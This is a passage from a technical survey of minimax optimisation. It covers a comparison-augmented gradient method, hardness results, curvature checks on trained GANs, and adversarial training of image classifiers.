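In 2023 Chae and colleagues asked whether any first-order method converges only to local minimax points, a question these methods leave unanswered. A first-order method may use only values of $f$ and its gradients, which rules out follow-the-ridge. GDA with a large ratio comes close when $B$ is invertible. Extragradient can also find some points where $B$ is not invertible, but the points it finds are only guaranteed to satisfy the necessary condition. Chae and colleagues linked the question to mode collapse and noted that diffusion models, which do not need a minimax objective, were largely replacing GANs.

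In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi partly addressed the problem of points that gradient descent ascent (GDA) misses. Their method, comparison-augmented GDA (CA-GDA), combines gradient steps with a direct check on whether the max-player could do better nearby.

The gradient part gives the max-player an anchor $v$, a slowly moving copy of $y$. With $\eta=1/(4L)$ and a pull of strength $s$, the proposed moves are

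$$x^+=x-\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\nabla_xf,\qquad \tilde y=y+\eta\big(\nabla_yf-s(y-v)\big),\qquad v^+=v+\frac{\eta s}{\gamma}(y-v).$$

At a resting point $v=y$, so the pull vanishes and both gradients are zero. Away from rest, the pull changes the curvature that the max-player faces from $B$ to $B-sI$, which is negative definite even if $B$ has zero eigenvalues. When $\gamma$ is large, the min-player then responds to the curvature

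$$A+C\,(sI-B)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

For $-x^2+2xy$ this is $-2+4/s$, which is positive for any $s$ below 2. The origin therefore attracts the gradient part of CA-GDA, whereas extragradient moves away from it.

The pull alone would also make false points attractive, since adding $-s$ to $B=0$ makes any flat direction look like a peak. The comparison step deals with this:

1. Draw a random point $\hat y$ within distance $\ell$ of $\tilde y$.
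2. Compare $f(x^+,\hat y)$ with $f(x^+,\tilde y)$.
3. Move the max-player to $\hat y$ if the gain exceeds a margin $\vartheta$, and otherwise to $\tilde y$.

The margin is

$$\vartheta=\ell\,\sqrt{L\,\ell\,\big(\|\nabla f\|+s\|y-v\|\big)}.$$

The square root in the margin makes the method work near both true and false solutions. Suppose the run is a small distance $r$ from a true solution where $H$ is invertible. The gradient is at least proportional to $r$, so the margin is at least proportional to $\sqrt r$. A random jump can gain at most an amount proportional to $r$, because no nearby reply gains anything at the solution itself. For small $r$ the margin exceeds this gain, so the method rejects every jump. Near a false solution, the possible gain stays fixed while the margin shrinks to zero, so a jump eventually succeeds.

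At the origin of $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$, with $L=9$ and $\ell=1/16$, the best possible jump gains about 0.0007. This gain exceeds the margin once the gradient term under the square root is below about 0.0002.

### Restarts and guarantees

Suitable values of $s$, $\gamma$ and $\ell$ depend on the unknown solution, so CA-GDA finds them by trial. Each trial uses a scale $\rho$, with $s=L\rho$, $\gamma=1/\rho^2$ and $\ell=\rho$. CA-GDA starts the early trials near the current point and halves $\rho$ each time. If enough of them fail, it draws new starting points from a Gaussian distribution around the original start and picks a random scale for each.

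A trial continues as long as its steps shrink fast enough. After $n$ steps, the next may be no longer than $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^n$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and $\tfrac12$ and is computed by the algorithm at the start of the trial. These bounds add up to $\alpha$, so a trial whose steps all satisfy them must converge, and Hu and Simchi-Levi show that its limit is stationary.

The local theorem covers every calm local minimax point where $H$ is invertible, including those with singular $B$. If the algorithm starts close enough to such a point, it converges to that point with at most a fixed number of restarts, and the distance shrinks geometrically after the last one. The theorem does not require other stationary points to be well behaved.

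By the global theorem, the algorithm converges with probability one to some calm local minimax point from any nonstationary start, provided that $H$ is invertible at every stationary point and at least one calm local minimax point exists. The proof rules out other limits. If $y^*$ is not a local maximum, the algorithm eventually finds a gain through its comparisons. If $y^*$ is a local maximum but the min-player's condition fails, the gradient part has an unstable direction, and a run from a random start converges there with probability zero.

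The table shows where each method settles when it starts near the origin, with a large ratio (which follow-the-ridge does not need) and a step size that its theory allows.

| | GDA | Extragradient | Follow-the-ridge | CA-GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per step | One gradient | Two gradients | One gradient and a linear system in $B$ | One gradient and two values of $f$ |
| $-3x^2+4xy-y^2$, a solution | Settles | Settles | Settles | Settles |
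| $xy$, a solution | Leaves | Settles | Undefined | Settles |
| $-x^2+2xy$, a solution | Leaves | Leaves | Undefined | Settles |
| $3x^2+4xy+y^2$, not a solution | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$, not a solution | Settles | Settles | Undefined | Leaves |

The 2026 result does not settle the 2023 question for neural networks, because it does not cover overparameterised discriminators, for which $H$ is singular. Its global guarantee also puts no bound on running time. It relies on a random restart eventually landing near a solution, which in millions of dimensions could take longer than any feasible run. Random comparisons also become less effective as the dimension grows. In a million dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about one thousandth along any particular direction. If the gain grows with the fourth power of the distance, as it does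 for $p$, a jump along a random direction gains about $10^{-12}$ times as much as a jump of the same length along the right direction.

Hu and Simchi-Levi list four open problems: handling solutions where $H$ is singular, handling solutions that are not calm, bounding the total number of queries, and handling noisy gradients and comparisons.

### Tests of the comparison step

Hu and Simchi-Levi compared CA-GDA with the two-timescale extragradient of Chae and colleagues and the alternating version of Kim and Kim. One test function was $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$, with its false point at the origin. The other had two variables per player:

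$$-\tfrac12x_1^2+x_1y_1-p(y_1)\;+\;\tfrac12x_2^2+x_2y_2+p(y_2).$$

In the second function, the first pair of variables should settle at zero, where $B$ is singular, and the second pair repeats the first function. Each method ran for 300,000 steps from the same 30 random starts, which were 0.00014 from the origin on the first function and 0.0002 on the second. CA-GDA used fixed settings without restarts, so the tests do not cover the restart procedure that the theorems depend on.

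CA-GDA approached the true solutions of both functions, judging by the median distance over the 30 runs. The other two methods approached the false point on the first function. On the second, their second pair of variables went to the false point while their first pair kept oscillating. The theory predicts this oscillation for two-timescale extragradient. The eigenvalues of the first pair have real part $1/(2\gamma)$ and squared imaginary part of about $1/\gamma$, so the method would need a step size above 1 to avoid this, but it used $1/36$.

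With the comparisons removed and everything else unchanged, CA-GDA also went to the false points. So the comparisons, not the anchor or the large ratio of 256, caused the escape.

A third experiment tested the margin on $xy$, where the origin is a true solution. Starting about 0.014 from the origin, CA-GDA with the margin accepted no random jumps in any of the 30 runs of 2,000 steps and steadily approached the origin. With the margin set to zero, it accepted a median of 1,005.5 jumps and stayed away from the origin. On $xy$ a jump of $\ell U$ gains $x\ell U$, which is positive half the time however close $x$ is to zero. The jumps could be as long as 0.5, so each one could undo all the progress from the gradient steps.

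These experiments isolate the mechanism well, but they give little evidence of how often it would matter. The chosen functions have a known false attractor, and every comparison run started beside it, where any method that is stable at that point would fail. None of the tests used a neural network, noisy gradients or more than two variables per player.

### How hard the search can be

Theory also limits what any such method can achieve quickly. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis studied points that meet a first-order condition. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it requires

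$$(x'-x)^{\top}\nabla_xf\ \ge\ -\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad (y'-y)^{\top}\nabla_yf\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

for all permitted $x'$ and $y'$. Away from the boundary, this means that both gradients are nearly zero. These are approximately the resting points of GDA, and papers in this area often call them local min-max equilibria. They are not local minimax points in Jin and colleagues' sense. The origin of $y^2-2xy$ on the square qualifies, although it is the max-player's worst reply.

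Such a point always exists when the sets are convex and compact and the score is smooth. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding one is PPAD-hard when a constraint ties the players' choices together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear scores if the two players have different constraints.

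Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the coupling constraint in 2026. The earlier proofs used a score of the form $F(x)^{\top}(x-y)$ and a coupling constraint that kept $x$ close to $y$. The slope in $y$ is then $-F(x)$, and the slope in $x$ is $F(x)$ plus an error proportional to $x-y$. The constraint keeps this error small, so a solution of the game also solves a PPAD-hard problem about $F$. Without the constraint, the error can be large.

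Bernasconi and Castiglioni gave each player many copies of its variables and added a term $M_i(x_i-y_i)^2$ for copy $i$, with the coefficients $M_i$ spread evenly from negative to positive. For some copies, this term nearly cancels the error, whatever the error's size. Then either the copies encode a solution to one PPAD-hard problem, or $x$ and $y$ nearly agree somewhere and give a solution to another.

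That proof needs many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the problem is already hard with one variable per player on a square. Any deterministic method that uses only values and gradients needs a number of queries at least proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. This rules out a method like bisection, which gains a fixed number of digits per query. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ multiplies the bound by 1,000 but would only double the queries bisection needs.

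They also proved the problem CLS-hard for methods that can inspect the program computing $f$. CLS consists of the problems in PPAD that can also be solved by repeatedly improving some measure of progress. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness. In two dimensions, searching a fine grid finds an approximate solution in a number of queries polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so the result concerns high precision, whereas the exponential bound in the introduction concerns high dimension.

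This is consistent with the convergence theorem for CA-GDA, which gives no convergence rate. The hardness results also don't measure the extra difficulty of finding a local minimax point, because the hard instances may not have one.

Finding a local minimax point is also hard in the worst case. If $f$ does not depend on $y$, its local minimax points are exactly the local minima in $x$ paired with any $y$, and Kim and Kim point out that finding a local minimum is NP-hard in the worst case. Gradient descent works in practice because the functions it is used on are usually easier. Kim and Kim aim for the same kind of guarantee as for gradient descent, which is convergence to points that satisfy a second-order necessary condition.

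## Checking whether a trained GAN sits at a local minimax point

Two small GANs trained on artificial data have passed second-derivative checks for a local minimax point. A larger GAN, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, produced good images but very probably fails these checks, because its discriminator could still improve. No one seems to have published the measurements needed to run the checks for the adversarial losses that now help train fast image generators.

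### Estimating eigenvalues without storing the matrices

The test needs two numbers at a stationary point, the largest eigenvalue of $B$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement $S$. Software can multiply $B$ by a vector $w$ without storing it, by differentiating the component of the gradient along $w$. Products with the cross block $C$ work in the same way:

$$Bw=\nabla_y\big(w^{\top}\nabla_yf\big),\qquad C^{\top}u=\nabla_y\big(u^{\top}\nabla_xf\big),\qquad Cw=\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}\nabla_yf\big).$$

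Multiplying the matrix by a vector takes only a few times as much computation as computing a gradient. An iterative solver such as the Lanczos method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and estimates the extreme eigenvalues from the results. Berard, Gidel and colleagues used a solver of this kind from SciPy in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

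The solver has to find the most positive eigenvalues of $B$. Suppose $B$ has eigenvalues of $-50$, $-40$ and $-30$, many more near zero, and one of $+0.1$. The positive eigenvalue makes the point fail the test, but a solver that returns only the few eigenvalues of largest magnitude will miss it. Berard and colleagues computed eigenvalues by magnitude, which is enough to reject a point but not to accept one.

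For the Schur complement, every product requires solving a linear system:

$$Su=Au-Cz,\qquad\text{where } Bz=C^{\top}u.$$

If $B$ is negative definite, the conjugate gradient method can solve the linear system in $B$ that each product with $S$ requires. A check that uses 100 products with $S$ and 50 solver steps for each takes about 5,000 products with $B$. A solver that starts from zero and stops early gives the max-player a weaker reply than its best, so $u^{\top}Su$ comes out too low and may be negative only because the solver stopped too soon.

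### Noise, flat directions and early stopping

Noise biases the check on $B$ towards rejection. Suppose two directions both have a true curvature of $-0.1$, and a random batch shifts one up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3. The batch estimate of $B$ then has an eigenvalue of $+0.2$, so the check fails. The bias in $S$ can go either way, because noise in $B$ and $C$ tends to raise the reply term, while taking the smallest eigenvalue tends to lower the result. It helps to compute all the products on one large, fixed sample and then check whether the signs are the same on a fresh one.

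Noisy gradients also keep the weights moving, so Berard and colleagues plotted the gradient field using several nearby points that performed well, and reported the median and the spread.

Flat directions produce many eigenvalues close to zero, whose signs mean little. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed exact Hessians for a classifier with only 386 weights, after ordinary training and refinement with full gradients. Most eigenvalues were near zero or slightly negative, and the largest was about 6. If ordinary minimisation leaves slightly negative eigenvalues, a slightly positive eigenvalue of $B$ is only weak evidence that a GAN is not at a local minimax point. In a solvable GAN model, *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) found equilibria that form a continuous surface, which includes both perfect recovery of the data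 and total failure. Small moves along this surface have no first-order effect on training, so the model's stability test covers only the directions that lead off the surface.

Zero eigenvalues of $B$ also make the linear system for $S$ unsolvable. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $S$ with

$$S_\lambda=A+C(\lambda I-B)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

for a small $\lambda>0$. When $B$ has no positive eigenvalue, damping can only weaken the max-player's reply. If $S_\lambda$ is positive definite, the max-player therefore has a reply to every small move by the min-player that raises the score. The developer still has to search the flat directions for a better reply at the original $x$, as in Hu and Simchi-Levi's false solution.

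Early stopping is harder to deal with because developers usually keep the weights that give the best images, and these need not be close to a stationary point. They also often evaluate a running average of the generator's weights, which the discriminator never trained against. Before testing such a generator, one has to freeze it and train the discriminator until the discriminator's gradient falls to zero. If the generator's gradient is still large after that, the point fails the first check and its curvature doesn't matter.

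### The Dirac-GAN

The Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a GAN small enough to check by hand. Every real sample is 0, the generator always outputs one number $x$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by one weight $y$. With the original GAN loss, the score is

$$f(x,y)=\ell(xy)+\ell(0),\qquad \ell(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The generator is correct at $x=0$. At the origin, $A=B=0$ and $C=\tfrac12$. As with $xy$, the origin is a local minimax point that GDA does not reach at any learning-rate ratio $\gamma$.

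A gradient penalty fixes this. It penalises the discriminator for a steep slope at the real samples, which here means subtracting $\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$ from the score. Fiez and Ratliff show that the origin is then a strict local minimax point for every $\mu>0$, with $B=-\mu$ and $S=1/(4\mu)$, and that it is stable at every ratio of the learning rates. The table shows roughly how many steps GDA takes to halve a small distance from the origin, with the generator's learning rate fixed at 0.01.

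| Penalty $\mu$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=8$ | $\gamma=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 465 | 116 | 58 | 64 |
| 1 | 139 | 258 | 268 | 272 |

With the weak penalty, raising the ratio helps until $\gamma=1/\mu^2\approx11$, where the run stops spiralling. Beyond that, the generator's speed falls towards a limit set by $S$. With the strong penalty, the run has already reached this point at a ratio of 1, and any increase slows it down.

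Fiez and Ratliff extend the result to larger GANs under the strong assumptions that the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator gives the same neutral output everywhere near the data. Because the discriminator is constant there, the objective has no slope or curvature in the generator's weights, so $A=0$ and the point is never a strict local Nash equilibrium. With the penalty, it is a strict local minimax point, apart from directions in which the weights change but the networks' behaviour does not. They also prove that the discriminator needs at least half as many weights as the generator. The rank bound from the section on second derivatives is stricter, because when $A=0$, $S$ can be positive definite only if the discriminator has at least as many weights as the generator.

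### Curvature measured in trained GANs

Berard and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10. They trained some with the original GAN objective and the non-saturating generator loss, $-\log D$, and others with WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, in which the discriminator estimates how far apart the real and generated distributions are. In each run they chose the best-performing weights, confirmed that the gradients were small, and computed the largest eigenvalues of each player's Hessian.

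In every case, the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so none of these points was a local Nash equilibrium. They could still be local minimax points, where $A$ may have negative eigenvalues as long as $S$ does not. But the GANs had not reached the ideal solution in Fiez and Ratliff's theorem, where $A$ is zero.

The discriminator of the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10 was also at a saddle, so $B$ has a positive eigenvalue and the point cannot be a local minimax point, whatever the Schur complement $S$ is. The non-saturating loss does not affect this conclusion, because it changes only the generator's objective. The main doubt is whether the point was stationary, since Berard and colleagues chose it for the quality of its images and estimated the curvature from part of the data. They did not measure $S$ for any of their GANs.

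Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, checked this on a GAN that learned a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They trained it with GDA and with a rule whose generator update accounts for the discriminator's response. At the end of each run, they computed the six smallest and six largest eigenvalues of each player's Hessian and of the Schur complement. Under both rules, the Schur complement was positive definite but the generator's own Hessian was not, so they classified the points as Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. The generator and discriminator both performed well at these points.

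Wang and colleagues checked the small GAN they had trained with follow-the-ridge on data with three peaks. No eigenvalue of $S$ was negative and no eigenvalue of $B$ was positive. These are the necessary conditions for a local minimax point, but they don't settle whether the point is one if any eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues of $B$ also include the effect of a small weight penalty.

Most later measurements concern the training dynamics, so they cannot show whether a point is a solution:

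- *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) plots the full spectrum of the Jacobian for a GAN with 723 weights. Many eigenvalues are real and some are imaginary, so parts of the run settle directly and others rotate.
- *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the Jacobian's spectrum during GAN training and classifies runs by the size of the largest eigenvalue. GDA can be stable at a point where the discriminator is playing its worst reply, so a stable verdict does not identify a local minimax point.
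- *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) found that runs with smaller average gradients along the way produced better images. The gradients are averages over the whole run, and say little about where it ended.

### Freezing one player

A developer can get some of the same information by freezing one network and training the other. Which network to freeze depends on the definition of a local solution being checked.

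| What to do | What it tests | If the moving player gains quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the generator, train the discriminator | Whether $y^*$ is a local maximum | Evidence against a local minimax point |
| Freeze the discriminator, train the generator | Whether $x^*$ is a local minimum with $y^*$ fixed | Evidence against a local Nash equilibrium only |
| Move the generator slightly, then let the discriminator reply nearby | Whether a small reply restores the score | Evidence against a local minimax point if the score stays lower |

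In all three tests, a gain may also mean only that training had not reached a stationary point.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) ran the second test on six GANs in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. They trained three standard types on MNIST and on CelebA, a dataset of faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the generator's objective fell rapidly from the start, and its images lost all their quality. A GAN can therefore produce good images without being at a local Nash equilibrium, but the experiment does not show whether these GANs were at local minimax points.

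They also prove that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium, because the generator cannot reproduce the data. One of their cases is simple enough to work through in one dimension. The data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator turns standard normal noise $z$ into $wz+u$ with $|w|\le1$, so its output is always too narrow. The discriminator is $as^2+bs$ for a sample $s$, and the objective is a Wasserstein GAN whose value function is a squared distance between the two distributions. The best generator has $w=1$ and $u=0$, and the best reply is $a=\tfrac12$, $b=0$. With $w$ and $a$ held at these values, the score is

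$$1+u^2-2\big(u+\tfrac b2\big)^2.$$

If the discriminator is fixed at $b=0$, the score is $1-u^2$, so shifting the generator's output in either direction lowers the score, which is better for the generator. If the discriminator adjusts to $b=-2u$, the score is $1+u^2$, so the same shift is worse for the generator. Here $A=-2$, $B=-1$ and $C=-2$, so $S=2$. The bound keeps $w$ at 1, and $a$ does not interact with $u$ to second order, so the best generator is at a local minimax point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

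Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can respond to the generator but is penalised for the squared distance it moves. Their definition measures the distance between discriminators as functions and requires a global optimum. If the penalty is instead $\tfrac\lambda2$ times the squared distance between weights, the local condition on the generator is that $S_\lambda$, the damped Schur complement, has no negative eigenvalue. This is the minimax condition at $\lambda=0$ and becomes the Nash condition for very large $\lambda$. In the example, $S_\lambda=-2+4/(1+\lambda)$, which is positive when $\lambda<1$.

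In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) trained a GAN on MNIST until it produced good images, then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator. The discriminator's loss dropped rapidly to almost zero, whereas it stayed steady when both networks continued to train. This rapid improvement means the discriminator was not at a local maximum, so the checkpoint was not a local minimax point. Schäfer and colleagues also note that joint training would eventually diverge from the checkpoint, so it was not a true resting point either.

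### Learning-rate ratios and image quality

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed giving the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates. Fiez and Ratliff say that paper mostly compared one fixed ratio of the two rates with several shared rates. They instead kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and varied the ratio. They trained on $32\times32$ images from CIFAR-10 and CelebA with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty of weight $\mu$, and ran each setting three times.

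The table shows the mean Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images as an image classifier represents them. Lower scores are better. All scores use a slow running average of the generator's weights.

| Dataset | Penalty $\mu$ | Updates | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 150,000 | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
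| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 150,000 | 24.60 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 300,000 | 22.40 | 18.50 | 17.72 | 18.45 |
| CelebA | 10 | 150,000 | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA | 1 | 150,000 | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.70 |
| CelebA | 1 | 300,000 | 5.72 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.21 |

A ratio of 4 gave the best mean in every row, though on CelebA after 300,000 updates its lead over a ratio of 2 was within the error. Most of the gain came from raising the ratio from 1 to 2. The weaker penalty was better at every ratio. This is the same trade-off as in the Dirac-GAN, where a higher ratio helps only up to a point and a strong penalty limits the generator's speed.

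Averaging the generator's weights helped most at a ratio of 1 on CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that a higher ratio already damps some of the rotation. But these 2020 experiments did not measure curvature, so they do not show that the better runs were closer to a local minimax point. A higher ratio also made the discriminator learn faster, which could improve the images for other reasons.

### Adversarial losses since 2025

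Recent work on GAN stability still relies on the Jacobian. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) uses its eigenvalues at an equilibrium to analyse local convergence. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty to the Dirac-GAN that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own weights, and proves that any positive penalty makes the equilibrium stable. At equilibrium the generator equals its average, so the penalty is zero and doesn't move the solution. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) adds a feedback controller to the gradients and reports that this removed oscillations in tests ranging from the Dirac-GAN to StyleGAN2-ada, a high-resolution image generator. Stopping oscillation makes a run easier to test, but the run may still end at a point that is not a solution.

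GAN losses have also returned in the distillation of diffusion models. A diffusion model builds an image in many steps, and distillation trains a generator to do it in one or a few, often with a discriminator's help. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) analyses the non-saturating loss in this setting. The gradient of this loss with respect to a generated sample is $-(1-D)$ times the gradient of the discriminator's logit (its output before conversion to a probability), where $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the sample being real. Under the minimax objective, the factor would be $-D$ instead. The two factors are equal only at $D=\tfrac12$, and at $D=0.1$ they are $-0.9$ and $-0.1$.

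A resting point of training with the non-saturating loss is therefore not generally a stationary point of the minimax score or a solution of the sequential game with the two actual losses. Wang and colleagues explain that when the players' losses are not exact opposites, the leader's gradient must include the effect of the follower's reply, so the two ordinary gradients need not both vanish at a local Stackelberg equilibrium. A developer has to choose one of these two games before applying the test. Distillation losses that do not involve the discriminator cause less trouble, since they add the same curvature to $A$ and $S$.

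The analyses of these losses are theoretical. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) argues that the generator faces a new loss surface after every discriminator update and that the equilibrium may be unstable. *ROAD* (2026) models a generator that shrinks the gap between real and generated features after a random matrix mixes them. If the matrix stays fixed, errors in some directions shrink slowly, but redrawing it prevents any direction from staying slow permanently. The model has no discriminator that learns, so it has no order of play to analyse.

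### Is GAN training a sequential game?

Wang and colleagues prefer to treat a GAN as a sequential game because the generator minimises a distance to the data only if the discriminator replies after it. They also cite Berard and colleagues' finding that good generators sit at saddle points of their own loss. Many developers give the discriminator extra steps or a higher learning rate, which also supports the sequential reading.

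Training practice is weaker evidence than it seems. Heusel and colleagues presented their rule as a way to reach a local Nash equilibrium, a concept that ignores the order of play. Fiez and Ratliff object that the proof covers only runs that start near such an equilibrium, so it assumes the stability in question. Developers also do not always give the discriminator the higher learning rate. Berard and colleagues set the discriminator's rate to a quarter of the generator's in their MNIST runs with the non-saturating loss, a ratio that favours the max-min order in simple models.

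The original algorithm is ambiguous too. Goodfellow and colleagues described the two networks as updating simultaneously, and *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) notes that alternating updates leave it unclear whether training solves the minimax or the maximin problem. But the update rule alone cannot settle the dispute, because GDA with a large enough step-size ratio takes near-simultaneous steps and still has the strict local minimax points among its stable points.

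Goodfellow's explanation of mode collapse, that training drifts into the max-min order, has some experimental support. When Farnia and Ozdaglar trained the generator against a fixed discriminator, the images deteriorated. In a test by Wang and colleagues, follow-the-ridge, which respects the order of play, recovered the modes that GDA had lost. But so did consensus optimisation, which penalises the gradients and doesn't account for the order. Drift into the wrong order is a plausible cause of mode collapse, but probably not the only one. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes a GAN that cycles from one mode to the next as the discriminator learns to reject each. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) found that mode collapse tends to occur when the generator's Hessian has large eigenvalues.

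Schäfer and colleagues reject the minimax explanation. An unrestricted discriminator can tell a finite set of real images from any generator's output, so the value function gives every generator the same worst score. Restricting the discriminator's slope avoids this but requires a measure of distance between images. The usual choice, the difference in pixel values, matches human perception poorly.

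"Implicit Competitive Regularization in GANs" argues that good generators are stable because both networks learn at once, an effect it calls implicit competitive regularisation. The paper tests this by stopping training on CIFAR-10 at different stages and training a new discriminator against each frozen generator. Every discriminator eventually became nearly perfect, but discriminators learned more slowly against generators that produced better images. On this view, training keeps generators whose flaws the discriminator is slow to find.

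Their simplest example fits the sequential view better than they suggest. On $x^2+10xy+y^2$, GDA converges to the origin when the min-player's step size is 0.09 and the max-player's is 0.01, even though $y=0$ is the max-player's worst reply to $x=0$. It diverges when both step sizes are 0.03 or when the original two are swapped. The origin is a local solution if the max-player moves first, since $A=2$ and $B-C^2/A=-48$, so competitive regularisation in this example means converging to the max-min solution. Their explanation of why the discriminator doesn't move also treats it as the leader, because it holds back to avoid a counterattack by the generator.

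The example does not refute their evidence from real networks. The MNIST checkpoint and the CIFAR-10 discriminator at a saddle suggest that a good generator need not be at a local minimax point, at least when the discriminator has no gradient penalty. The points that passed the test came from small GANs, and a gradient penalty makes the test easier to pass by giving $B$ negative curvature.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 with competitive gradient descent, in which each player allows for the other's next step. Without any explicit penalty, this GAN reached the highest inception score (a measure of image quality based on a classifier) of all the combinations they tried. Each step took more computation than a step of ordinary training because the method solves a linear system. They did not measure $B$ or $S$ at the point the run reached, so the result does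 not show what kind of point it was.

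## Checking adversarial training of classifiers

The order of play in adversarial training is fairly clear, because the algorithm searches for new perturbations before every update of the classifier's weights. But the local minimax definition is a poor guide to whether the classifier is robust, because it covers only small changes to the perturbations that the search found, and an attacker can use a completely different one. The most useful check is therefore to freeze the weights and attack the classifier with a stronger search than the one used in training.

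### How the training works

Mądry and colleagues train on small batches of images. For each image $s$ with label $c$, they do the following:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation $\delta$ within the limits.
2. Repeat the step $\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_sL(\theta,s+\delta,c)\big)$ several times.
3. Move the weights $\theta$ down the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images.

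The sign function moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss, and $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ returns any pixel that has passed its limit to that limit. Researchers call this search projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step from the original image to the limit.

On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 and searched for adversarial examples in 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the limit was 8 and the search took seven steps of 2. With seven steps, each weight update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

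In GDA the max-player's variable $y$ carries over from one step to the next, but in this procedure it restarts at random every time an image comes up. The results on learning-rate ratios assume that $y$ carries over, so they don't apply directly. The procedure is closer to gradient descent on the value function $\varphi$, with an estimate in place of the true inner maximum.

### Where the local definition fits badly

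The max-player's variable $y$ contains one perturbation per training image. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 perturbations with 3,072 values each, or about 154 million variables. If the images don't affect each other's loss, $B$ splits into one block per image, and a developer can check each perturbation separately. The constraints, the kinks in the network and the number of good perturbations are harder to handle than the size of $y$.

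Suppose a perturbation is at a corner of the allowed set, with every pixel at its limit, and moving any pixel inwards would lower the loss at a nonzero rate. A small enough change in the weights does not change the sign of any of these slopes, so the best nearby reply is still the same perturbation. The local minimax condition then only requires the weights to be a local minimum of the loss on a fixed set of perturbed images. That is the local Nash condition, so at such a point the max-player's right to reply makes no difference. (The conditions for constrained players also cover perturbations with only some pixels at their limits.)

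Kinks affect the pixels that are not at their limits. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, is linear in the image within each of many small regions. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and it is convex in the network's outputs. So within each region the loss is convex in the perturbation, and $B$ has no negative eigenvalues. If some pixels are free to move, a local maximum must therefore lie on a kink or where the loss is flat in those pixels, and the test for a strict local minimax point cannot pass. Ma and colleagues also state their conditions for scores with kinks, using one-sided derivatives, but checking every relevant direction in a large network would take a lot of computation.

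The definition also includes only one perturbation per image, though many may raise the loss almost as much. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at local maxima about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. But the losses at these maxima were very similar, with no outliers. A small change in the weights can therefore make a distant perturbation the worst one, as in the cosine example.

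Mądry and colleagues took the similar losses as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

### What an approximate search guarantees

Jin and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training. At each step, a search finds a $y_t$ whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true maximum for the current $x_t$, and $x$ then moves down the gradient $\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t)$. After $T+1$ steps, the method returns one of the visited points at random. Up to an error from the imperfect search, the method cannot cycle forever away from every stationary point of $\varphi$, as GDA can.

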